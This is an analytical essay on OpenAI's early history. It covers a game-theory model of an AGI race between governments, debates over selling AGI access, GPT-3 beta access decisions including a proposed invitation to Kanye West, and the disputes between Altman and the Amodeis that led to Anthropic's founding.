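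If only one country accelerates, the slower one has a chance x, less than one half, of getting there first. Accelerating alone improves a country's prospects by (0.5 − x)(A − B), but the country loses c by doing so. If the improvement is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, in which both hold back if each expects the other to, and both race if each expects the other to race.

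For example, suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter. Accelerating alone is worth an extra 2. If c is 1, both countries accelerate and get 5 each, though they would have got 6 each if both had held back. If c is 3, neither wants to accelerate first.

The model doesn't include a company selling AGI, but it can show what a sale would do. An auction of exclusive rights widens the gap between A and B, because the winner gets AGI and the loser gets only what the winner allows. A joint project narrows the gap. Suppose the partners agree to share the benefits, so that whoever gets there first receives 7 and the other receives 5. Accelerating alone is then worth only 0.5, which is less than a cost of 1, so two countries that would have raced can both hold back. Narrowing the gap would lose an auctioneer money, because the bids (17 and 24 in the earlier example) rise with each state's fear of its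 rival.

Abraham and colleagues also let the race run over many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each and smaller returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. If countries fix their strategies at the start, restraint is stable when

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

where p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C is the interim return to a country when both hold back, and F is its interim return from accelerating alone. With the numbers above and c at 1, the square bracket equals 1. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, restraint has to pay about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to pay 1 more, nine times as much. So cooperation is easiest while AGI seems far away, and a lab that raises money by telling governments it is only a few years off makes cooperation harder.

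Countries are more likely to cooperate if they can punish each other for breaking an agreement. If AGI is unlikely enough in any one round, cooperation can last as long as both do better in the meantime by holding back than by racing. But Abraham and colleagues stress that a country can only punish what it can detect, so stable cooperation requires a way to check what the other side is doing. Partners in a joint laboratory could do this by having their own scientists in the building, while bidders in an auction learn at most what their rivals are willing to pay.

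This analysis assumes that the two countries are equally capable and equally well informed, and that one of them will build AGI. Russia and the United States were far from equal in AI in 2017. The thresholds are useful for showing the direction of each change's effect, but they are not forecasts.

### The case for taking governments' money

Someone at OpenAI in 2017 could have made a decent argument that leaving Russia and China out was riskier than bringing them in. AGI might be coming whatever OpenAI did, and if a single country built it, everyone else would have to live with what that country decided. Governments paying for a shared project would have less reason to start rival ones, and their money could fund slow, expensive safety work that brings in no revenue.

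The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since developed a version of this that resembles the countries plan. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies build AGI and sell shares to investors worldwide. Foreign governments, including "major powers that might otherwise be considered strategic rivals", could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. Bostrom hopes that this would give rivals an alternative to hostility and make them somewhat less willing to join a risky race.

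He also thinks it would be fairer than a national project. If the United States nationalised AGI, 95.8 percent of the world's people would have no share in it. Bostrom compares the options using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0, where everybody has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He puts an American national project at about 0.96, even if all Americans shared in it equally, and worldwide ownership of stocks at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. Neither is very equal, but he would say the realistic alternatives are worse. OpenAI ended up turning to a single American corporation, Microsoft, instead of governments.

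Governments that buy shares in an AI company get something quite different from what the bidders would have got. Shares bring profits and votes, and China can own some without shutting Russia out. The company stays under the laws of its home country, whose government can set safety standards and stop it from developing more advanced models until it meets them. A lab that had auctioned AGI to the highest bidder would find it harder to announce a delay for safety testing.

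To guard against confiscation, Bostrom wants the home government to promise not to nationalise the company. He also suggests spreading its data centres over several countries, which could seize them as a last resort if that government broke its promise. The auction had no such protection. Even with it, owning 20 percent of the shares would not let Beijing stop the American government from using AGI for its own military. A cautious Chinese government might therefore buy the shares and carry on with its own project, in which case the race would continue with the rivals also funding each other.

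Bostrom's proposal also somewhat resembles Clark's prisoner's dilemma. In the single-company version, Bostrom suggests that cooperating governments could help the company get far ahead by restricting competitors' access to advanced chips. A country that stayed out could then neither share in the project nor easily build its own, so not investing would again be kind of dangerous. The version with several companies avoids this but has more competition between them.

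A stake for one government would do little to spread control. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, discusses the idea that Washington might take 5 percent of the company. That stake would make OpenAI more American, and other countries would have as much reason to race as before.

### Which of Amodei's objections hold against any sale

Amodei warned in December 2017 that the plan would intensify an arms race. He was right about an auction, provided that governments took OpenAI seriously. He was also right about a quiet sale to one friendly government without bidding, because other governments would still fear a rival's exclusive rights. The warning applies much less to a project that all the main rivals can join on similar terms. An AI version of the International Space Station, OpenAI's own comparison, would not meet that condition if it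 excluded China, as the real station does.

His warning about human rights applies to any deal that lets a repressive government use AGI, including a place in a consortium. Shares of the kind Bostrom describes are safer in this respect because a shareholder doesn't get the technology itself. An auction also fails to account for harm to outsiders. Jehiel and colleagues count only the seller's and bidders' gains and losses when they call an outcome efficient. The people who would live under AI surveillance don't bid, so the harm to them never lowers the price, and a government that fears its own population may be willing to pay more than anyone.

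The objection about moral legitimacy is plainly correct about the scheme that earns 24, in which the seller delivers nothing and collects what amounts to protection money. But as QbitAI retells it, Amodei objected to any trade of future AGI use for money. That goes too far, because every company that charges for its models, including Anthropic, trades access for money. A promise of priority is what would have ruined OpenAI's claim to serve all of humanity, because it gives one government, however friendly, something that everyone else has to do without.

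## What was Kanye West offered, and who decided who could use GPT-3?

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving outside users of its choosing early access to GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text a user typed. Published accounts give few details of Altman's proposal to add West or how Clark stopped it, but the episode is easier to judge alongside the rules OpenAI had made for its language models and a quarrel over which customers it had approved.

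### What Altman proposed

In Long Yue's summary of Roose's article, Altman met West in 2020 and proposed letting him into the private beta, a trial period before general release in which a company chooses who can use a product. West had just posted a video in which he appeared to urinate on a Grammy trophy, and Long Yue calls his mental state extremely unstable. QbitAI describes West more mildly but gives more detail about Clark. In its account, Clark objected at once because he thought it too risky to give such a public figure a powerful model that was still in testing. QbitAI may have added part of that explanation itself.

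West posted the video on 16 September 2020, during a dispute with his record company. He was also running for president, having announced his candidacy on 4 July. If the video was recent when Altman suggested West, the proposal came in the autumn, when the beta was at least three months old and Amodei's group was less than three months from leaving.

Clark was judging an erratic celebrity who was running an odd presidential campaign. The antisemitic statements that made West notorious came two years later, in the autumn of 2022.

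IBTimes UK's headline has OpenAI "courting" West, and it isn't clear that this happened. Altman may have made the proposal to West when they met, or only to his own colleagues. QbitAI writes that he wanted to invite West, which fits the second possibility, and in that case West may never have received an offer at all. Neither retelling says whether he was interested or what he would have used the model for. Neither reports any comment on the episode from Altman, OpenAI or West. (Altman does say that he can't remember a separate dispute, over a clause in Microsoft's contract, and it would be easy to mistake this for an answer about West.)

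Under the usual terms, West would have received a login to GPT-3, not a copy of the model. GPT-3 ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, and testers sent it text through an API, an interface that lets one program use another over the internet.

Outsiders had been using GPT-3 all summer by September 2020, so it would also be wrong to call it an unreleased model at that point. OpenAI had described it in a research paper in May and opened the private beta on 11 June, initially as a free two-month trial, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). The day before Roose's article, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back a new model on safety grounds, which may have added to the confusion. That model was GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), and it has nothing to do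 with West.

### How OpenAI rationed its language models

OpenAI's leaders had been thinking about access since GPT-2, the model before GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could write coherent paragraphs on most subjects. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, the company published only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". People might use the full model to write fake news articles, impersonate others or produce spam at almost no cost.

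The small version was 8 percent of the full model's size. In May OpenAI published a version about a quarter of the full size and began to call its approach a "staged release", according to MIT Technology Review. A half-size version followed in August and the full model in November. The pauses gave OpenAI time to see how people used each version before publishing a larger one. Meanwhile, selected research institutions studied the full model and looked for ways it could be misused. OpenAI concluded that both the stages and the partnerships were worth repeating. Clark co-wrote the report that reached this conclusion, so he was defending a policy he had helped make when he objected to West.

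Releasing a model in stages doesn't let OpenAI take it back if spammers start using it later, because anyone can copy the files once they are public. With GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, OpenAI kept the model and controlled who could use it. In its launch post, OpenAI promised to cut off anyone who used the service for "harassment, spam, radicalization, or astroturfing" (faking a grassroots campaign). It also said it couldn't foresee all the consequences, and gave this as a reason for starting with a private beta.

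In one respect, though, the service made misuse easier. Fortune (2020) reported Brockman as saying that customers would need "no machine learning expertise", whereas running GPT-3 directly took a good deal of skill. Anyone who could type now had the skill to use it, including spammers, so preventing misuse depended more on OpenAI's choice of users.

VentureBeat wrote at the launch that the API would bring in revenue as well as help OpenAI learn what went wrong when people used its models. The Next Web observed that the company had once withheld a text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell one. The two announcements were 16 months apart. But OpenAI's safety argument for keeping control of the model was sound whether or not the model also made money. Because safety and revenue both supported the same decision, we can learn little from the launch about which OpenAI would put first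 if they conflicted.

### Who approved the users

Would-be testers joined a waiting list and told OpenAI what they wanted to do with the model. Others had been using it since before the launch. VentureBeat's list of these early users includes Reddit, the study app Quizlet, the legal research company Casetext, the companion chatbot company Replika, and the Middlebury Institute, where researchers study violent extremism. Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't sell the service for uses that broke its ethics code, which prohibited spam and harassment.

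These rules govern what people do with the model, and West had apparently not proposed anything they prohibited. They don't specify what kind of person may have an account or who inside OpenAI made the final decision on an application.

The West episode partly shows who decided who could use GPT-3. Altman could propose someone, and Clark, his policy director, could stop it. Clark may have had formal authority over the beta, or he may have talked Altman out of the idea. In the second case, Altman deserves some credit for listening, since he ran the company and could presumably have insisted. Either way, the internal check worked as well as most companies could hope, because a colleague whose job was to worry about such things objected to a doubtful idea and it went no further.

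OpenAI still gives some users access before others, but it now bases that decision on more than a colleague's opinion of them. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 (Zimubang) reports in *GPT-6 Astra上线，AGI时代真到来了吗？* (2026) that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first admitted only a small number of organisations and cybersecurity users it had vetted, and told ordinary subscribers to wait a few days. Two days before the release, OpenAI had announced that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. OpenAI had no such framework in 2020, so Altman and Clark had no agreed level of danger to check GPT-3 against.

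### How risky was one rapper?

Altman's idea had some merit. Companies often give new products to celebrities, and a songwriter is a natural person to try a model that writes text. OpenAI later gave visual artists early access to its image generator DALL·E 2, and filmmakers early access to its video generator Sora. It also wanted to learn about uses it hadn't thought of, and West would very likely have found some.

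The scale of the risk was also small, because one man typing into a web page can't produce much propaganda. By March 2021, GPT-3 was generating 4.5 billion words a day for more than 300 apps, according to OpenAI figures that VentureBeat reported. Replika was putting a language model in front of lonely people, which seems like an ordinary business to investors and makers of copycat apps but carries a more serious risk than a celebrity's experiments.

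Clark nevertheless had the better argument. OpenAI's main safeguard was that it could cut people off, which works poorly for someone with around 30 million Twitter followers. If GPT-3 had produced something vile and West had posted it, closing his account the next morning would have been too late to stop people from seeing it. The model was quite capable of producing such text, and OpenAI said in its launch post that it was still building tools to help users control the output. Cutting off a famous man whom the chief executive had personally invited would also have been awkward, so OpenAI might have hesitated.

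West was also running for president, and OpenAI's list of prohibited uses included astroturfing. Clark doesn't raise this in either retelling, though as policy director he probably thought of it. West's campaign was too small for a text generator to have changed the result. The likelier harm was a scandal about an AI company helping a presidential candidate, which would have hurt OpenAI much more than voters.

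Later events also suggest that famous testers were never the main problem. In a review of its first two years running the service, OpenAI found that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, such as spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies. Political manipulation did occur, but the people behind it hid their identities. OpenAI's *Operation "Uncle Spam"* (2025) describes a China-origin network that used ChatGPT to write posts on both sides of divisive American issues and gave its accounts AI-generated profile pictures. OpenAI banned the accounts after a tip from Meta. Checking applicants' names does little against users like these, so OpenAI has to monitor what they do with the service after they get access.

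In November 2021, fourteen months after the Grammy video, OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3. Any developer in a supported country could then sign up, so an assistant could have opened an account for West.

### The two customer lists

The dispute over the customer lists bears more directly on whether Altman was honest with his colleagues. During the private beta, Amodei was worried about misuse and asked Altman which customers OpenAI had approved. Altman sent him a list. Amodei later said he had found a longer one that Altman had not mentioned.

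Long Yue describes both documents as lists of approved customers. QbitAI says that the first list had gone through internal approval, but it calls the second only a longer version, with extra names that Amodei couldn't account for. According to QbitAI, he suspected that the leadership had bypassed the review process to sell the product faster. If the extra customers had approval, Altman gave an incomplete answer to a direct question. If they had access without approval, OpenAI was ignoring its own safeguard, which was a bigger problem than his answer. If they were only applicants or sales prospects, Altman had answered correctly.

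There are several innocent explanations for the two lists. OpenAI was admitting new users throughout the beta, so a list from August would be longer than one from June. Different teams may have kept their own records, with one including the companies from the pilot and another leaving them out. Altman may also have asked somebody for the list and forwarded whatever he received, as chief executives often do.

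Using a short list to hide other customers from Amodei would also have been risky. He ran research at a small company, and his own people had built the model, so he was likely to hear about the other customers eventually, as he did.

On the other hand, Amodei knew how a beta works and would have expected the list to grow, so it is hard to believe that he took offence merely because it did. Altman also had a possible motive for withholding names, since a cautious vice president who saw the full list could object to some of them. Amodei's private notes make it less likely that he invented the episode years later, but someone collecting examples of dishonesty will probably include some honest misunderstandings.

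The longer list is therefore weak evidence by itself, because a growing beta would have produced one anyway. The dates matter much more. If OpenAI had already approved the extra customers when Altman replied, he gave Amodei a wrong answer, either carelessly or deliberately. If it approved them later, his list was out of date by the time Amodei found the longer one.

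## What else divided Amodei from OpenAI's leaders between 2018 and 2020?

Amodei had distrusted Altman's answers for at least a year when he found the longer customer list. Much of that distrust came from a quarrel over Microsoft's money, which IBTimes UK's headline doesn't mention. OpenAI's leaders also fought over who could work on the language models and who got credit for them, and Altman once accused the Amodeis of plotting against him.

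### A promise to help the competition

In the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other lab that shared its values, took safety seriously and was about to reach AGI first. It worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise became known as the merge-and-assist clause.

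Two labs in a close race will both be tempted to skip safety tests. By dropping out, OpenAI would give the leader time to run them. OpenAI kept much discretion, since it would judge for itself whether another project was safety-conscious and how close it was to AGI.

Helping a rival finish AGI would mean handing over researchers, models and computers, and the simplest way to do that is to let the rival buy the company. Long Yue calls an acquisition the most likely way for OpenAI to carry out the promise. If Microsoft can block an acquisition, OpenAI could still stop training its own models or lend a few people to the other lab, but the largest part of the promise would depend on Microsoft's consent. If the leading lab belonged to Google, Microsoft would have to let a billion-dollar investment pass to one of its biggest competitors when AGI might be two years away and OpenAI was worth more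 than ever, and almost any board would refuse.

### What Altman told Amodei about Microsoft

By 2019 OpenAI needed investors and was creating its capped-profit arm to attract them. According to Long Yue, Amodei disliked this commercial turn because it gave up the lab's freedom from having to make money. Microsoft had liked OpenAI in 2016 partly for that freedom. In an internal slide deck from that August, described by GeekWire, the company noted that the lab was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and that its research could improve Microsoft's reputation in AI.

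Holden Karnofsky also objected to the new structure. He ran a philanthropy that took the dangers of AI seriously, sat on OpenAI's board and was married to Daniela Amodei. He thought the structure severely undervalued the nonprofit and said he couldn't support it in good faith. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker account of the vote. Notes from the time record Karnofsky voting against the structure, but the official minutes record him abstaining. A lawyer for the board had warned that a dissenting vote might prompt an investigation. OpenAI says that several employees remember an abstention.

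Dario Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the Microsoft deal. The first was to preserve the merge-and-assist clause, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. When he confronted Altman, Altman denied it existed. Amodei read it aloud, pointing to the text, and then made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman told The New Yorker that he doesn't remember this.

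Eighty per cent is too high by any count, because the promise takes up only part of one of the Charter's four principles. But OpenAI would have wanted to do much of the rest anyway, such as staying at the cutting edge of AI, while keeping this promise could have meant losing the whole company.

Roose's version, as Long Yue retells it, involves a different lie. Amodei insisted that Microsoft should have no veto over a future takeover, and Altman told him that Microsoft wouldn't agree. Amodei was convinced that Altman had either given way to get the deal done or never raised the demand, and had then lied about it. In QbitAI's summary of the same article, Altman promised to deal with the demand, failed to get it into the contract and let Amodei believe that they had already discussed this.

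These accounts are hard to reconcile. If Altman had already said that Microsoft insisted on a veto, Amodei could hardly have been surprised to find one in June. The accounts are easier to reconcile if Altman blamed Microsoft only after a colleague had confirmed that the provision was there. That order is a guess, but it affects who could settle the matter. The colleague could say whether Altman denied a provision that was on the page in front of him. Only Altman and Microsoft's negotiators know whether he ever asked them to drop it.

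Altman may have made an honest mistake. Investors often ask for the right to block a merger, so Microsoft's lawyers may have added the provision routinely, and chief executives don't read every line of every draft. But Altman knew that this was the first item on Amodei's list. If he told Amodei, without checking, that the provision didn't exist, he was at least careless about something he had promised.

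Karen Hao (2025) writes in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book on OpenAI, that Amodei saw Altman's lack of transparency about the deal as immoral behaviour that could endanger humanity, not just as the usual manoeuvring of a Silicon Valley executive.

OpenAI's leaders had their own reasons to be impatient with Amodei. 凤凰网's (Ifeng's) *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in The Information, describes how his safety team worried, before GPT-3's training had even begun, that the model might reach AGI. The worry held up Microsoft's billion dollars for months. GPT-3 turned out to be nowhere near AGI, so the worry must have looked like an expensive false alarm to the people paying for the computers. It also explains why Amodei fought so hard over the merge-and-assist clause, since the clause could apply within a year or two if the next model might be AGI.

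Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the agreement with OpenAI gave Microsoft rights to intellectual property but no control over the company, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). That doesn't contradict Amodei's story, because a company can have the power to block mergers without being able to make any other decisions. OpenAI has since moved away from its promise to step aside for another lab, which by 2026 could have meant helping Anthropic. The principles it published that April no longer mention the promise, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

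Brockman defended OpenAI's changes of structure in September 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that no existing corporate structure fully fits the work OpenAI has to do. OpenAI has "innovated so much on corporate structure around the core of this mission", he said, but the mission itself doesn't change. He said he couldn't see any other way OpenAI could have got to where it is.

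The deepest disagreement behind the Microsoft quarrel was probably over how to protect OpenAI's aim. Brockman sees structures as tools that OpenAI can replace as long as it keeps its aim. Amodei expected OpenAI to give up that aim once it became expensive, unless something binding protected it. According to QbitAI, he wrote to colleagues in 2019 that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure could override it.

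### Who could work on the language models

Amodei's quarrel with Brockman was older and more personal. In 2017 Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing every employee and their contributions. Between 10 and 20 percent of the staff of 60 then lost their jobs, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Hagey writes that Amodei was horrified and thought the firings needlessly cruel. After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei and Altman agreed that the staff had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever as leaders. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever wouldn't be in charge, and Altman agreed.

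At a later meeting about who reported to whom, Brockman mentioned that Altman had told him and Sutskever they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. All three men confirmed to The New Yorker that the arrangement existed. Farrow and Marantz described it as a secret deal in which Altman got the title of chief executive in return, which Altman disputed. Brockman called the arrangement informal and "purely altruistic" in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, and said that he and Sutskever had objected to it.

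Altman could technically keep both promises, because Brockman and Sutskever could be able to dismiss him without running the company. But that ability still gave them influence over him, and Amodei had stayed on the understanding that they would have less power. Amodei had good reason to feel misled, even if Altman had only been trying to reassure everybody.

The next fight was over the language project, which grew out of Radford's research. Brockman wanted to work on it. He told Stratechery that he kept coding for almost a decade after he became chief technology officer at Stripe and found it hard to let go, so he probably would not have liked being left out of the lab's most promising research.

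Dario Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep Brockman off the project, which Daniela Amodei led with Radford. Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Dario Amodei to let him in. Daniela Amodei also told Brockman no. When Altman asked her whether there was any way to make it work, she offered to give up her position rather than have Brockman on the project, and Altman asked her to stay. Dario Amodei then listed many reasons for keeping Brockman out at a staff meeting, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. Radford was mortified because he felt that senior executives were using his preferences to fight each other. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave in.

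Project leaders usually have a say in who joins, and if Radford really didn't want Brockman there, the Amodeis had a decent reason to refuse. But keeping a co-founder out of his own lab's most important research was a remarkable use of power, and Dario Amodei could have made his case without telling the staff what Radford had said about a colleague. The only reason of his that Hagey gives concerns who could work with whom, so there is little sign that safety was at stake. Altman also backed down, which makes it hard to see the Amodeis as people he simply ignored.

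### Credit, promotion and an accusation

As GPT-2 and GPT-3 made Amodei better known, he complained that Altman underplayed his role. He was annoyed that Brockman went on a podcast to discuss the Charter, because Amodei had contributed more to it than Brockman had. Amodei found out about the Obama meeting only because Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide.

In 2019 Amodei asked to become vice president of research. Altman agreed, and in November he told the board by email that Amodei would report directly to him and receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. Altman added that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in", which suggests that someone had complained about this. Executives don't usually settle with a board how much publicity one of them will get, so the issue had probably caused real trouble.

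This was five months after the confrontation over Microsoft. Amodei had asked Altman, who he thought had lied to him, for a promotion that put him directly under Altman. He may have thought a higher position would let him protect safety work better, or he may not yet have given up on Altman. Some of his concern about credit was probably vanity, though a reputation at a research lab also brings influence over what the lab does next.

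The peace lasted a few months, until Altman called Dario and Daniela Amodei into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. In Hagey's account, Altman said he had heard this from another top executive. Daniela called in the executive, who said she had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

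Farrow and Marantz, drawing partly on Dario Amodei's notes, give a stronger account, in which Altman accused him and Daniela Amodei of plotting a coup. A person who had heard about the exchange recalled Altman saying "I didn't even say that" and Daniela answering "You just said that." Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior", according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the same article.

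Altman therefore accepts that he accused them of something. How serious the accusation was and whether he made up his source are still disputed. The executive's denial counts against Altman, but she might have warned him in private and then lost her nerve when Daniela questioned her in front of him.

Altman's suspicion was also understandable, because Daniela Amodei's husband was on the board and Altman had given Brockman and Sutskever a promise that could cost him his job. It is proper to encourage staff to tell a board about their boss's faults, but the boss may well see it as a plot.

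Sutskever later reached much the same view of Altman as Amodei had. In 2023 he assembled 70 pages of messages to persuade the board that Altman and Brockman shouldn't run OpenAI, and the board fired Altman. This supports Amodei's complaints better than anything Amodei's co-founders say, because he and Sutskever were never close and he had wanted Sutskever out of power in 2018. But Farrow and Marantz found no single decisive piece of evidence in Sutskever's or Amodei's papers, only many deceptions that each look minor alone. The Decoder notes that an internal investigation cleared Altman after his return, but Mowshowitz dismisses it because it covered only narrow questions and never led to a published report.

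By March 2020 OpenAI's executives were getting on so badly that Altman asked them to write reviews of one another. Brockman wrote a long one accusing Daniela of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. He first showed it to Altman, who called it "tough but fair". Daniela rebutted it point by point, and the argument became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw his review.

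It is unclear which processes Brockman meant. According to QbitAI, Daniela clashed repeatedly over safety with him and with Mira Murati, another OpenAI executive. If he was complaining about safety checks, he and Daniela may have been describing the same procedures, which slowed his work but which she thought necessary. If he meant ordinary approvals that she used to control other teams, his complaint was fair.

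### The case against the Amodeis

Dario Amodei's habit of ending arguments with "because safety" annoyed colleagues outside his group. QbitAI writes that the phrase made anyone who disagreed sound as though they didn't care about safety, and that some of OpenAI's leaders suspected he was using it to gain control over decisions.

This is a fair complaint even if he was right most of the time. People who can't question a safety argument without looking irresponsible will stop questioning it, and then nobody catches the mistakes. One such mistake, the fear that GPT-3 might be AGI, delayed a billion dollars.

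The siblings also gathered a circle around them. By 2020 its members had private Slack channels and talked in safety jargon that non-technical staff couldn't follow. Others called Dario's group "the pandas"; he had worn a panda costume to his sister's wedding. He made many of his team's code repositories private while OpenAI was still encouraging researchers to share their work, according to Ifeng, and pushed for a review of research that might be dangerous to publish. He wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and gave colleagues printed copies.

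Some of this secrecy followed from Amodei's beliefs, and OpenAI had predicted in its Charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. But keeping a result from the public is different from keeping it from colleagues, who might have found an error in it. Amodei was also inconsistent in resenting Altman for withholding information while his own group kept so much to itself.

Brockman thought he had seen this tendency before Amodei joined. In early 2016, he, Amodei and Karnofsky argued about how to build AI at the Amodeis' shared house in San Francisco. Brockman said that if the technology was going to change everybody's life, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. The other two doubted that they should broadcast the boldest predictions, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. Hagey writes that Brockman came to see this disagreement as a core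 difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei has since become one of the most outspoken public figures on what AI will do to society, so he either changed his mind or had only meant that the time wasn't right.

Amodei could also be hard to work with. Ifeng's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times profile, reports that former colleagues described him as energetic and extremely stubborn. After an argument, he would sometimes shut himself in the office library and watch YouTube videos to calm down. A person who had talked with him defended his temper to Roose, saying that there was a new crisis every day and that if Amodei didn't explode, Altman would do something else crazy within 24 hours.

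The charges grew sharper after he left. Besides accusing the Amodeis of wanting power, OpenAI employees privately call them hypocrites for warning about AI while speeding up the race to build it. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerators*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar charge, but its author objects because AI is, in the author's view, moving far too fast. The essay covers eight people who worked with OpenAI and went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic, most of whom directly helped scale up or release GPT-2 and GPT-3. The author knows of no safety progress that could justify the speed-up they caused, but admits that leaving out their other good work "feels unfair".

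There is a lot of truth in this. Hao points out that several of OpenAI's successes began as safety projects, including the research on scaling and the method of training models on human feedback. Amodei's group built the models that convinced Altman there was something to sell. Amodei could answer that other labs would soon have built them and that careful people should build them first, but OpenAI's leaders could say the same. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) that Amodei has also admitted that Anthropic struggles to balance safety against commercial pressure.

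The charge that Amodei wanted power is probably true too, but it is little evidence of whether he was sincere. Someone who was merely ambitious would want control over AGI, and so would someone who believed that it could kill everyone and that Altman was a liar.

### Safety, honesty and standing

Some of these quarrels were about safety and others were about honesty. The argument about merge-and-assist was about safety. A contract without Microsoft's veto would have settled it, and Amodei and Altman could have disagreed about it even if they trusted each other completely. But if Altman had said at the start that Microsoft wouldn't give up its veto, Amodei would still have objected to the deal but would have had no reason to call him a liar. The conflicting promises of 2018 were also about honesty. Amodei might have accepted Brockman and Sutskever's hold over Altman, or refused to stay, if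 Altman had told him about it.

The fights over Brockman's exclusion from the language project and Amodei's from the meeting with Obama were about power and standing, and such fights also happen at companies outside AI. Neither a safety rule nor a truthful answer would have changed either outcome. The accusation of plotting began as the same kind of fight, but became a dispute about honesty when Altman denied what the Amodeis had just heard him say.

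Amodei told Bloomberg in June 2026 that he saw no point in arguing with someone when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, *Why argue with someone when you don't have...*, 2026). That explanation covers safety and honesty but omits his own standing at OpenAI, which few people would give as a reason for leaving a job. He may not have been able to separate the three himself. Once he stopped believing Altman's promises about safety, he trusted only the authority to make the decisions himself, and his colleagues could reasonably see each request for it as ambition.

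## Why did Amodei leave, and how much did these episodes count?

Amodei was looking to leave OpenAI by 2019. According to Long Yue, he considered moving to DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London. He knew DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, well. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang, he says he has known Hassabis for 15 years and cites him as an example of a competitor he trusts.

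Jared Kaplan proposed instead that Amodei take everyone who cared about safety and start a company. Kaplan is a physics professor who led OpenAI's research on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. In QbitAI's version, Kaplan asked Amodei why he didn't open his own lab if he was going to be uneasy wherever he went.

Nobody reports the month of this conversation. Altman made Amodei vice president of research in November of that year. The promotion may have kept him from leaving, or he may already have had it and still been dissatisfied. Either way, he was thinking about leaving before OpenAI had any GPT-3 customers and before Altman proposed West as a tester.

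### The conditions for staying

By late 2020 a group had formed around Dario Amodei that included Daniela Amodei, Clark and Kaplan. Hagey reports that Altman went to Dario Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei answered that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. Roose adds the most far-reaching condition, that Amodei's safety team be able to stop the release of new products.

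Altman had good reasons to refuse. Amodei could have vetoed any product OpenAI wanted to sell, and he would have answered only to a board that included his brother-in-law. Few chief executives would agree to that, even for someone they got on with. But a weaker arrangement would have been worth little to Amodei because, unlike a veto, it would have depended on Altman's promises, and Amodei believed Altman had already broken his promise about Microsoft.

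Long Yue writes that Amodei expected a refusal and hoped the demand would push Altman into a compromise. We therefore can't tell how much less Amodei would have accepted. Hagey's sources remember him saying "nothing less", but people often say that when bargaining.

During the talks, the seven future founders used a secret Slack channel called "BATNA". The name stands for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a business-school term for what a party will do if negotiations fail. The group's alternative was to start a new company. According to QbitAI, they used the channel to discuss which researchers to take, where to raise money, how many chips they would need and what to call the company.

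Because the channel was secret, it couldn't put pressure on Altman directly, but it helped them hold out, since they knew where they would go if he said no. It also makes it hard to say when they decided to leave. They were choosing a company name while still negotiating, so they probably didn't expect the negotiation to succeed.

### The divorce

Once it was clear that Altman wouldn't meet the conditions, the group hired lawyers. Daniela Amodei led the exit negotiations, which the participants called "the divorce". The two sides agreed on these terms:

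- **Hiring:** the departing group had a few weeks to recruit OpenAI employees, and then had to leave the rest alone for a year.
- **Research:** they could take some internal research documents with them.
- **Public comments:** neither side would disparage the other in public.

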